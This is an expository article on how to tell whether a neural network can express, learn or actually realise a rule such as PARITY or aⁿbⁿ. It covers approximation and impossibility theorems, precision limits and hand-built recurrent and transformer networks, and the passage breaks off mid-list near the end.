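# What evidence shows that a neural network can represent a rule, structure or capacity

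## Three things that "can represent" may mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple arithmetical operations and contains many adjustable numbers. Changing these numbers makes the same design compute a different function. Researchers in computer science, linguistics and philosophy have argued since the 1960s over whether such networks can represent a grammar rule, a logical form or an algorithm. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "can" is ambiguous. Saying that a network can represent a rule may mean that suitable numbers exist, that training finds them, or that one particular trained network has them. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

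### The parts of a network

The notation f_θ(x) means a network's output on the input x, where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the network's fixed design: how many layers of operations it has, which results feed into which operations, and what arithmetic each operation performs. The usual training method, gradient descent, starts from random weights. It compares the network's outputs on examples with the desired outputs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these two steps many times. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. They change from input to input, whereas the weights stay the same after training.

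A network small enough to check by hand has most of these parts. Its input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its output is 1 if the number of 1s among them is even:

h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, otherwise 0

h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, otherwise 0

output = 1 if h₂ − h₁ + 0.5 > 0, otherwise 0

The architecture consists of two inner units and one output unit, each of which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The weights are nine numbers: four multipliers of 1 on the inputs, the thresholds 0.5 and 1.5, the multipliers −1 and 1 on h₁ and h₂, and the final 0.5. On the input 10, the activations are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, the last sum is −0.5, and the output is 0, which is correct because the input contains a single 1. With the output reversed, this network is the two-bit case of one that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986 and that Chiang and Cholak explain in *Overcoming a Theoretical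 Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022).

Most of the evidence concerns two larger families of architecture. A recurrent network processes a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new state, which is a fixed-size list of numbers, from the old state and that symbol. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with an added memory cell and "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell's content to keep, overwrite or pass on.

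A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes all positions of a string in parallel through a stack of layers. For every position, each layer computes a weighted average of numbers from other positions, a step called attention, and then passes the result through a small network like the one above. Because an average ignores order, the transformer also adds to each symbol a positional encoding, a list of numbers that depends on the symbol's place in the string.

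### PARITY and aⁿbⁿ

PARITY is the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The strings 0110, 11000 and 0000 do (zero is even), but 1011 and 1 do not. Some papers give the answer 1 to the odd strings instead, but the choice doesn't matter here, because a network that computes one version computes the other once its last step is reversed. Flipping any single bit changes the right answer, so Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, call PARITY in a sense the most sensitive of the Boolean functions, which map bit strings to 0 or 1. A person with a pencil can easily solve it by reading the string from left to right and keeping a single bit that flips at every 1.

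The set aⁿbⁿ contains the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The strings aab, abab and bbaa are not in it. One bit of memory is not enough to decide whether a string belongs, because anyone reading it from left to right has to remember the number of a's until the b's end, and that number has no upper limit.

### The three claims

Let g be the target function, such as PARITY, and let the domain D be the set of inputs on which the claim is supposed to hold.

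The function g is *expressible* on D by an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it:

there is a θ such that f_θ(x) = g(x) for all x in D.

It is *learnable* if a stated training procedure, on stated data, reliably finds such weights. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and usually in the choice and order of the examples, so the weights it returns, θ̂, vary from run to run, and the claim is about a probability:

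Pr[ f_θ̂(x) = g(x) for all x in D ] ≥ 1 − δ, for some small δ.

Whether a task can be learned depends on the learning method. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a relative of PARITY, in which the learner must work out from examples which of the d input bits affect the answer, is hard for training that uses only the gradient averaged over the examples. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, solves the same task with a number of examples proportional to d and a number of steps proportional to d³, so it would be false to call the task "unlearnable" without naming a method.

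Finally, g is *realised* in a particular trained model, with weights θ′, if

f_θ′(x) = g(x) for all x in D.

This formula has no "some θ" and no probability in it. It concerns one list of numbers.

People who say that a model "has" a rule often mean something stronger. A rule usually works through intermediate variables, such as the running bit in the pencil method for PARITY. In this stronger sense, part of the model's activations stands for that variable, and the model uses it. Let v(x) be the variable's value on input x, and s(x) the relevant part of the activations. The first condition is that the same key recovers v(x) from s(x) for every x in D. The second is that replacing s(x) with s(x′), taken from another input x′, changes the output to what the rule gives when v(x′) replaces v(x). A model can meet the first condition and fail the second, in which case its activations carry the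 information but no later computation depends on it.

### What follows from what

If a trained model computes g on D, its weights are a θ that computes g on D, so g is expressible. Weights worked out by hand that compute g on D also show this. An exhibited instance is a network, hand-built or trained, that someone has shown to do what the claim requires. The two-bit network above is one, since anybody can check all four of its possible inputs. Learnability also implies expressibility, because no procedure can return weights that do not exist.

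A network can fail to learn a function that it is able to express, and PARITY is the standard example. Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that let a two-layer transformer compute PARITY at every length, and the network had perfect accuracy when they ran it on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits. But when they trained transformers with the same number of layers and attention heads and the same positional encodings, training failed, as it did with many other settings they tried. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, conclude that the existing theory of what transformers can express does not explain what gradient descent finds in practice.

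A failed training run is therefore weak evidence about what is expressible. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list the possible causes when accuracy does not rise: the network may be too large and fit chance features of its training examples, the search may be stuck far from a good solution, or the architecture may have no suitable weights at all. The function is inexpressible only in the last case, and the accuracy curve does not show which case occurred. A single successful run proves that g is expressible and that this one model computes it, but establishing learnability takes many runs because it depends on how often training succeeds.

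Right answers do not determine the internal structure that produces them. For PARITY on strings of up to N bits, one program flips a running bit at each 1, another counts the 1s and checks the last binary digit of the total, and a third looks the string up in a table of 2^(N+1) − 2 stored answers. All three compute the same function on those strings, but inputs just outside that range sometimes show the difference. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested small language models on multiplication. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got every product up to 20 × 20 right and then gave 42 for 1 × 21. Sato takes this as a sign that the model had memorised a multiplication table in that range. That is a reasonable guess, but 400 right answers and one wrong one are not enough to settle it.

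A single network that represents a rule refutes the claim that no network can, but it doesn't support the claim that networks generally do. The gap between the two claims can be large. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that a transformer with randomly drawn weights fails on PARITY, with probability 1, at every sufficiently large input length, if its output has to clear a fixed margin. Weights that succeed do exist, but they are so rare that a random draw has zero probability of hitting them. Systematicity is the property that whoever can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John", and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) shows that much of the dispute over it concerns this gap between what some network can do and what networks generally do.

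Negative results, like positive ones, apply only to the kind of network studied. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that perceptrons without an inner layer cannot compute XOR, which is PARITY on two bits with the output reversed. The two-bit network above has an inner layer and computes it with nine weights. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) makes the related argument that if one type of architecture fails to explain a capacity of the brain, it does not follow that the brain uses some favoured rival.

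### What a claim has to fix

"Transformers can compute PARITY" is still too vague for evidence to support or refute. It leaves open the domain, the tolerated error, the numerical precision, the number of computing steps and the use of tools, and changing any of these can make a true claim false.

The domain matters most. The 1986 design of Rumelhart and his co-authors works for strings of exactly n bits and needs n inner units, so each length needs its own network. A claim about all lengths requires one setting of the weights to answer correctly on infinitely many strings. If the training strings were all short, it also requires length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. A claim may also be true of a model at one length and false at the next. Sato tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model from December 2025, on short bit strings, using a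 fixed prompt and taking the most probable output at each step. The model was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits, but on 11000, which has two 1s, it wrongly answered 1, for odd. Under that prompt, the model therefore realises PARITY up to length 4 but not up to length 5.

Accuracy can mislead on both tasks, in opposite ways. Any rule that ignores even one bit of the input agrees with PARITY on exactly half the strings of a given length, because flipping the ignored bit changes the parity but not the rule's answer. A network that uses 99 bits out of 100 can therefore still score only 50 per cent. With aⁿbⁿ, a network that always answers "no" is right on 99.9 per cent of the 1,024 strings of ten a's and b's, because only aaaaabbbbb belongs to the language.

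When a network outputs a probability, one must also define what counts as a yes. In Chiang and Cholak's basic construction, the output approaches ½ as the string grows. The network is correct at every length if any output above ½ counts as a yes, but it fails on long strings if the output must exceed ½ by a fixed margin. Kövér and colleagues show that, under the stricter test, no transformer with the usual form of layer normalisation can recognise PARITY, or any other non-constant function, at arbitrarily long lengths. Layer normalisation divides activations by their spread, with a small constant ε added to prevent division by zero, and the result holds whenever ε is above zero. If ε is exactly zero, Chiang and Cholak's network can be made arbitrarily confident. Chiang and Cholak conclude that whether a network can recognise a language, do so with confidence, or learn to do so are separate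 questions.

Limited numerical precision can make a provably correct construction fail in practice. The basic construction is correct at every length only in exact arithmetic. On a string of 9,999 bits, its formula gives an output within five billionths of ½. The common 32-bit number format has no value that close to ½ except ½ itself, so a computer that stores the output in this format records a tie. Limited precision also prevents a recurrent network from recognizing aⁿbⁿ at every length. A fixed number of stored numbers, each of fixed precision, allows only finitely many states, so two different counts of a's must eventually produce the same state. PARITY avoids this problem because it needs only two states.

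Whether a network can compute a rule also depends on how many steps it can take. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer computes PARITY at all lengths and that two layers suffice. The known two-layer constructions rely on unusual assumptions, such as positional encodings that depend on the length of the whole string. Without those assumptions, their construction uses four layers. A language model can also take extra steps through chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate results and uses them as further input. If it writes the running parity after every bit, it never has to combine more than two bits at a time.

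When a language model can use tools, a claim about what the system can do concerns the model and its tools together, and the results do not carry over to f_θ alone. For example, a model with access to a programming environment can pass the string to a one-line program that counts the 1s, so the weights only have to copy the string correctly and write that line. Sato observes that a model with a calculator may have no upper limit on multiplication, although it can still go wrong in deciding whether to call the calculator and in using the result.

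## Proving that suitable weights exist, or that none do

Mathematicians can sometimes determine what an architecture can express by proving, for an idealised network, that suitable weights exist or that no weights would work. They don't need to build or train a network to do this.

### Universal approximation

The best-known positive theorem concerns networks with a single inner layer. With m inner units, such a network computes

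G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

Here x is a list of d numbers, each w_j·x is a weighted sum of them, and σ is the activation function, a fixed curve that every unit applies to its sum. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took σ to be any continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. He proved the following:

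for every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]^d and every tolerance t > 0, there are a number m and weights such that |G(x) − f(x)| < t for all x in the cube.

In Cybenko's theorem, the number of units may depend on both the function and the tolerance, so the theorem does not give one network size that is enough for every function. It does not give the weights either, because Cybenko argued by contradiction. If networks could not get arbitrarily close to some continuous function, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result in analysis, there would be a nonzero distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube under which every possible unit averages to zero. Cybenko showed that no such distribution exists.

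*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved the theorem for every σ that never decreases and runs from 0 to 1, including abrupt thresholds. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) extended it to activation functions that are not polynomials. Polynomials don't work because a sum of degree-3 polynomials, for example, has degree at most 3, however many units the network has.

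The theorem does not specify how wide the network must be. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of exceptions. If the Fourier transform of f meets a certain bound, which roughly means that f does not oscillate too fast, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/m.

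For tasks on bit strings, Hornik and colleagues proved that m inner units can exactly reproduce any m chosen answers on m chosen inputs. PARITY on strings of 20 bits would take 1,048,576 units this way, one for each string, although the 1986 design of Rumelhart and his co-authors needs only 20. The same method works equally well for answers chosen by coin flips. Universal approximation is therefore no evidence that a network represents a rule, since it holds for every function, including those that follow no rule.

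The theorem also covers only inputs in a bounded region. As a single input x grows, the output of a network of S-shaped units approaches a constant, while sin x continues to oscillate between −1 and 1, so the error repeatedly reaches about 1 or more. PARITY presents the same problem if the network's input is the number of 1s. With m threshold units, the output can change at most m times as that number rises, but the correct answer changes at every step, so the network must make a mistake somewhere between 0 and m + 1. If the network receives the bits separately, each input length needs its own network, as in the 1986 design.

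The theorem also does not cover training. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. These are the only possible causes for the networks they studied, whose size can grow without limit, but a network of fixed size may also have no suitable weights.

### Storing a stack in one number

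A recurrent network can process strings of any length, and if its numbers have unlimited precision, it can in principle carry out any algorithm. The standard mathematical model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, which follows a finite set of instructions to read and write symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent networks of fixed size can simulate every Turing machine, a property called Turing-completeness.

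Their proof stores the tape in the activations. The tape to the left of the current cell works as a stack, a list in which one can add, read or remove only the top item, and the tape to the right is another stack. A stack of bits b₁, b₂, b₃, …, with b₁ on top, can be written as the number

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

In base 4, each 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3. Let clip(z) be z cut off at 0 from below and at 1 from above, and let the network use this as its activation function. It can then work on the stack with simple arithmetic:

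read the top bit: b = clip(4q − 2)

remove the top bit: 4q − (2b + 1)

add a new bit c: q/4 + (2c + 1)/4

check whether the stack holds anything: clip(4q), which is 1 if it does and 0 if not

For the stack 1, 0, 1, the number q is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Then 4q − 2 is about 1.44, which clip turns into 1, the correct top bit. Removing that bit leaves 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the stack 0, 1. The encoding skips the digits 0 and 2 so that stacks with 0 on top have codes below ½ and stacks with 1 on top have codes of at least ¾. This gap allows a continuous function to read the bit exactly. To carry out an operation only when a condition s equals 1, the network computes clip(q + s − 1), which gives q if s = 1 and 0 if s = 0.

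On a computer, limited precision keeps the stack short. The common 32-bit number format keeps 24 binary digits and each stacked bit takes two, so one number can hold a stack of 12 bits. Suppose a network checks whether a string has the form aⁿbⁿ by adding a 0 to the stack for every a and removing one for every b. From the thirteenth a onwards, adding a 0 leaves q unchanged, because rounding removes the last digit. The network then wrongly accepts 13 a's followed by 12 b's and rejects 13 a's followed by 13 b's. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, a number keeps 8 binary digits, so the stack holds only 4 bits.

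A laptop also has finite memory, and people still say that it can run any program. The network is comparable in that its weights, like the laptop's program, stay the same when somebody provides more memory, in this case a longer number format. But its encoding is far more fragile than a memory chip. Removing an item multiplies q, and any error in q, by 4, so after ten removals the error is about a million times larger. A theorem that needs exact arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about a trained network, whose weights are unlikely to be exact multiples of ¼.

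Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are also Turing-complete, provided that they can write symbols and read them again. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the Turing machine's steps have to go into the written output. Each written symbol records one step: the current instruction, the symbol the machine wrote, and the direction it moved. To find out what the current cell contains, the network adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, then uses attention to find the machine's last visit there. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the number of written symbols is proportional to the number of steps. The numbers of layers and heads are fixed, but the network can differ for each input length, with greater width and a larger vocabulary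 for longer inputs. These results therefore apply to transformers that have unlimited room to write and whose precision or size grows, and they have no bearing on what transformers compute in a single pass.

### Proving that every choice of weights fails

Proving that a network cannot express a function requires ruling out infinitely many settings of its weights at once. Hahn did this in 2020 for PARITY, for transformers with hard attention. An attention head computes a score for every position. In the usual softmax attention, the head outputs an average of the value vectors from all positions, each weighted in proportion to e^score. In hard attention, it outputs only the value vector from the highest-scoring position.

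A hard-attention head reads only one position, but every bit can influence which position has the highest score. A single head can therefore compute AND, the task of saying whether all the bits are 1, by giving 0s a higher score than 1s, so that it reads a 0 if the string contains one. Since AND depends on every bit, just as PARITY does, that dependence alone doesn't prove that a few heads cannot compute PARITY.

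Hahn's proof uses random restriction, a method from circuit theory. Amiri and colleagues give a strengthened form, which runs as follows.

1. Fix the bits at some of the N input positions and leave the rest free. Any share of free positions below 100 per cent will do, for example 90 per cent.
2. Choose the fixed bits so that they capture the attention heads, much as a single 0 captures the head that computes AND. A random choice succeeds with a probability above zero, so a successful choice exists.
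3. Each activation, including the one that produces the answer, now depends on at most c input positions. The number c depends on how many layers and heads the network has, but not on N.
4. On a long enough string, 90 per cent of N is more than c, so the answer ignores at least one free bit, and the network does not compute PARITY.

The argument holds for any numerical precision, any positional encodings, and any functions computed by the small networks between the attention steps, but it requires hard attention. Softmax attention can average over all positions to get the proportion of 1s in the string, and Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network uses this proportion to compute PARITY.

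A single layer of softmax attention still cannot compute PARITY, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved with a different method. They used average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flipping changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length N. For PARITY it is N. In a single layer, each head outputs fractions whose numerators and denominators are weighted sums of the input bits, so the decision depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree. A 2014 theorem by Kane limits how often such signs change when one bit flips. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can therefore grow no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound is nearly exact, because one layer can compute MAJORITY (are more than half the bits 1?), whose average sensitivity grows like √N. The proof allows unlimited precision and positional encodings that depend on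 the length of the string, so neither would enable one layer to compute PARITY.

### The circuit class TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal obtained a more general limit in 2023 by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, with a separate circuit for each input length. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the functions that circuits can compute when their depth is the same for all input lengths and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of N. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, each with any number of inputs. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1.

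If each number inside a transformer has a number of bits proportional to log N, where N is the length of the input, then a threshold circuit of fixed depth can perform every operation in a layer, including multiplying, dividing and adding up N terms. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ N is about 20, which is roughly the number of bits needed to number the positions. A fixed number of these layers still forms a circuit of fixed depth, so every function that such a transformer computes in one pass is in TC⁰.

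PARITY is also in TC⁰, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not explain why transformers have trouble with it. The circuit has one threshold gate for "at least one 1", another for "at least two 1s" and so on up to N, followed by a layer that checks whether the number of active gates is even. The theorem only sets an upper limit, so a function's membership in TC⁰ doesn't guarantee that a transformer can express it.

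For problems that seem to lie outside TC⁰, the limit depends on a conjecture. The class NC¹ contains the functions that circuits with two-input gates can compute at a depth proportional to log N. It includes all of TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, no log-precision transformer can, in a single pass and at all lengths, evaluate nested formulas of ANDs and ORs, or decide whether a path connects two points of a graph. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, the argument that transformers cannot evaluate these formulas fails. Hahn's theorem and the one-layer theorem do not depend on any unproved conjecture.

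Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in 2022 that hard-attention transformers of fixed depth stay within the smaller class AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the threshold gates. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that PARITY is not in AC⁰, so the result that these transformers cannot compute PARITY also does not depend on a conjecture.

### What written steps add

In chain of thought, a model runs through all its layers again for each symbol it writes. A model with 30 layers that writes 1,000 symbols performs up to 30,000 layers of computation in sequence. If the number of written symbols may grow like a power of N, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of N. Whether P is larger than TC⁰ is another open question. For hard attention, the gain is certain, because written steps make PARITY easy to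 compute, which is otherwise impossible.

Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer has to write a number of symbols proportional to N to compute the PARITY of N bits. Their proof extends Hahn's. After the random restriction, each written symbol depends on a limited number of input bits, and fixing those bits fixes the symbol. If the transformer writes far fewer symbols than there are input bits, every symbol can be fixed this way while some input bits remain free. The final answer then does not depend on the free bits, so it cannot be correct for PARITY, which depends on every bit. Writing the running parity after each bit therefore uses the fewest symbols possible, up to a constant factor.

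A similar split holds for every task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading from left to right. Hard attention either solves such a task without any written steps or needs a number of steps proportional to N, never an intermediate number such as log N. Transformers also differ from Turing machines in how many steps they need. A Turing machine has to read all N bits to compute AND, whereas a transformer computes it in one pass.

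The theorem does not cover softmax attention, which can compute PARITY with no written steps. An experiment by the same researchers suggests that in practice softmax networks need written steps much as the networks in the theorem do. They trained transformers on strings of 1 to 500 bits and supplied the running parity only after every k-th bit. Over three runs, the networks succeeded up to about k = 3. Filler dots in place of the parities helped much less, even when there were far more dots than input bits. The experiment shows only what training found in one set-up, so other weights might still work with shorter chains.

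### A small constant that reverses the verdict

Layer normalisation divides activations by √(s² + ε), where s is their spread. Theorists often set ε to zero to simplify the mathematics, but Kövér and colleagues' impossibility result for non-constant functions holds whenever ε is positive. The network must answer "yes" with an output of at least ξ and "no" with an output of at most −ξ, for some fixed margin ξ > 0. With a positive ε and this margin, every choice of weights fails on long enough strings, even for FIRST, the task of saying whether the first bit is a 1.

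The reason lies in the averaging. When attention spreads over N positions, flipping one bit moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/N. Layer normalisation can magnify this small difference again, because it divides by the spread. Suppose the spread is 1/N. With ε = 0, normalisation brings it back to 1 at every length. With ε = 0.00001, the default in the PyTorch software library, it brings the spread to 0.95 for N = 100, to 0.30 for N = 1,000 and to 0.03 for N = 10,000. The magnification per layer can never exceed 1/√ε, so over a fixed number of layers the total effect of flipping one bit is at most C/N for some constant C. But a flip that changes the right answer has to move the output from one side of the margin to the other, a distance of at least 2ξ. This is possible only if

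N ≤ C/(2ξ).

Kövér and colleagues use a related argument to derive a limit on how many different functions one architecture can compute with this margin when its weights are bounded. The limit is the same for every N, but the number of functions on N bits is 2^(2^N), or about 18 billion billion for six bits.

But C can be very large. For two layers and ε = 0.00001, the part that comes from normalisation is about 10 billion, so the proof doesn't rule out success on strings far longer than any model reads. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may begin only beyond practical lengths, and the transformers they trained learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem limits claims about all lengths, but it is not a reason to expect errors at length 1,000.

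If ε is exactly zero, the magnification has no upper limit and the general impossibility no longer holds. Weights for PARITY are still too rare to find by random draw, but the researchers conjecture that a random draw has a nonzero chance of finding weights for MAJORITY.

The choice of positional encoding can also reverse the result. The constant C is independent of N only if the position vectors stay within a fixed size. In the four-layer network for PARITY that Kozachinskiy and colleagues published in September 2026, the position vectors grow with the position, and there is no layer normalisation. The growing vectors let the network concentrate its attention almost completely on a single position however long the string is, so the gap between "even" and "odd" does not shrink. The two 2026 theorems therefore give opposite answers on whether softmax transformers can compute PARITY at every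 length with a fixed margin, and both are correct because their assumptions differ. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, one component of the growing vectors, the tenth power of the position, exceeds the largest representable number at around position 7,100.

### Checking whether a theorem applies to a real model

People often cite these theorems for models that do not meet their assumptions. Commercial language models use softmax attention, for instance, so Hahn's theorem does not prove that they cannot compute PARITY. The TC⁰ limit applies to one pass, so it does not show that a model which writes thousands of symbols before answering cannot find a path through a graph. Conversely, a Turing-completeness proof is no reason to expect a model to follow an algorithm when it has to answer immediately. The table compares the usual assumptions with the properties of a typical language model.

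| Property | What theorems assume | What a typical language model has | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Unlimited (Siegelmann and Sontag), or proportional to log N (Merrill and Sabharwal) | A fixed format, often of 16 bits or fewer | Whether rounding merges states that a construction keeps apart. Rounding also makes outputs jump, which proofs about smooth functions do not allow for. |
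| Attention type | Hard (Hahn; Amiri and colleagues) or softmax (Kozachinskiy and colleagues; Kövér and colleagues) | Softmax, although many trained heads put most of their weight on a few positions | Whether the proof still works when a head can average over all positions. |
| Depth | One layer, or any number that stays fixed as N grows | Usually dozens of layers | Whether the theorem gives a number. One-layer impossibility tells nothing about 30 layers. |
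| Length | All lengths, all sufficiently large lengths, or a separate network for each length | One set of weights and a limited context window | Whether failures begin inside the window, and whether one set of weights serves every length. |
| Margin | Any lead over the wrong answer, or a fixed margin ξ | The most probable symbol, or a random draw | How the model chooses its output. A tiny lead is enough for the most probable symbol if it survives rounding, but not for a random draw. |
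| Layer normalisation and positions | ε = 0, ε > 0 or no normalisation; bounded or growing position vectors | Usually ε > 0 and bounded position information | Whether a positive result needs ε = 0 or growing vectors. |
| Intermediate steps | None (TC⁰), proportional to N, or a power of N | Anything from an immediate answer to many thousands of symbols | Whether the claim concerns one pass or the whole written chain. |

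## Building a network by hand that does the task

Building a network by hand gives its actual weights, whereas Cybenko's theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Anyone can then run the network on any string, count its units, and change a weight to see how much error in its weights the network tolerates. Testing covers only finitely many strings, but the builder also knows why each weight has its value, and that explanation can show that the network is correct on the rest.

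### PARITY on three bits

Three inner units and one sum compute PARITY for strings of three bits:

h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 0.5, otherwise 0

h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5, otherwise 0

h₃ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 2.5, otherwise 0

output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃

Unit k fires when the string contains at least k 1s. Only the number of 1s matters, so four cases cover all eight strings:

| Number of 1s | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
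|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Each additional 1 in the input switches on one more unit. The units alternately add +1 and −1 to the output, so the output is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. The 1986 design, which Chiang and Cholak set out in full, extends this pattern to n units, and all n² multipliers between the bits and the units are 1.

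Padding with zeros lets the network handle shorter strings, but longer strings need a new network. If a fourth bit feeds the same three units, 1111 switches on all of them and the output is 1, which is wrong because four is even. Adding a fourth unit with the multiplier −1 fixes this, but the new network fails on five 1s.

### A counter for aⁿbⁿ

An LSTM can process strings of any length with one set of weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built one for aⁿbⁿ, following a recipe that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had published in 2018. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next, with # marking the start and the end of the string. It has three memory cells, each of which follows the usual LSTM update:

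c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here f_t is the forget gate, i_t is the input gate and g_t is the proposed change to the cell. Each gate applies the curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which runs from 0 to 1, to a weighted sum. The proposed change comes from tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Lan and colleagues gave both gates a constant term of 127 and set their other weights to 0. Since σ(127) is almost exactly 1, both gates stay fully open, or saturated, whatever the input, and the update becomes

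c_t = c_{t−1} + g_t

In the counting cell, the weight behind g_t is 127 for an a, −127 for a b and 0 for #, which tanh turns into +1, −1 and 0. The cell therefore holds the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. On aabb it goes through 1, 2, 1, 0:

| Symbol read | g_t | Count c_t | Prediction for the next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | 0 | a (0.7) or end (0.3) |
| a | +1 | 1 | a (0.7) or b (0.3) |
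| a | +1 | 2 | a (0.7) or b (0.3) |
| b | −1 | 1 | b |
| b | −1 | 0 | end |

The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 match the random process that generates the strings. The other two cells hold a constant 1. An output gate lets through one cell at a time: one constant after #, the other after an a, and the count after a b. If the count after a b is 0, nothing gets through, and the constants in the last layer produce the prediction "end". Only 16 of the 96 weights in the LSTM cell are nonzero, and each is 127, −127 or 254.

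After n a's and m b's, the count is n − m, which first reaches 0 when m = n. This proves that the network is correct for every n, provided that the open gates equal exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, σ(127) falls short of 1 by about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶, so the count would leak very slowly and the predictions would go wrong when n reaches roughly 10²⁷. In the common 32-bit format, σ(127) rounds to exactly 1, so the count does not leak.

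Rounding also damages the count, though much later than it damages the stack encoding in the previous section. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the count stops rising when the network reads another a. In bfloat16 the count stops at 256. Lan and colleagues ran the network on every n from 1 to 1,500, and it predicted the next symbol correctly at every step where that symbol is certain.

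That test used only strings that belong to the language, so it does not show what the network does with other strings. After abab the count is 0, and the network predicts the end of the string just as it does after aabb. The only sign that it rejects abab is the low probability, about 0.00006, that it gave to the second a. Anyone using it as a recogniser therefore has to check the probability of every symbol, not just the last prediction.

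### PARITY in a transformer

Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer computes PARITY at every length by turning a question about the number of 1s in the string into a question about a position. Let k be the number of 1s, and let n be the number of positions, including position 0, which holds a marker in front of the string.

1. The positional encoding gives position i the number i/n, and also +1 if i is even or −1 if i is odd.
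2. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which yields k/n and 1/n.
3. At each position, a small network computes [max(0, k−i−1) − 2·max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1)]/n. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position k.
4. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The network subtracts the "even" average of the marks from the "odd" average. The difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

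For 101, k is 2 and n is 4, so position 2 carries the mark ¼. If the heads favour their positions moderately (a score of 1 against −1), the difference is −0.095 and the output is 0.476, just below ½, which means "even". For 111, the mark moves to position 3 and the output is 0.524. The positional encoding already labels every position as odd or even, so the weights only have to select position k, and the network never calculates whether k is even.

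The construction is fragile because the weight that produces k/n has to be 1. If it is 1.01, a string with one hundred 1s puts the mark on position 101 and the answer flips. Chiang and Cholak varied this weight and found that the error oscillated so rapidly around the correct value that gradient descent would have difficulty recovering the solution even from a slightly wrong starting point. They also acknowledge that i/n is not a standard encoding. Most positions in a language model have no access to n, because causal masking restricts each position to itself and earlier ones.

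Later constructions removed some of these assumptions but added others. In 2025, Kozachinskiy and Steifer gave a three-layer construction that doesn't use the string's length, but every position had to attend to the whole string, and they set no limit on how fast the position vectors grow. That same year, Yang and colleagues needed only two layers and no positional encoding beyond a start marker, but they used hard attention and layer normalisation with ε = 0.

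The four-layer transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoids all of these assumptions. It also looks for position k and reads off whether k is odd or even, but it has to find the position by a longer route:

- One layer gives each 1 the attention weight 1 and each 0 the weight α/n, for a small constant α. The resulting average is proportional to 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ = α(1/k − 1/n), so it encodes k.
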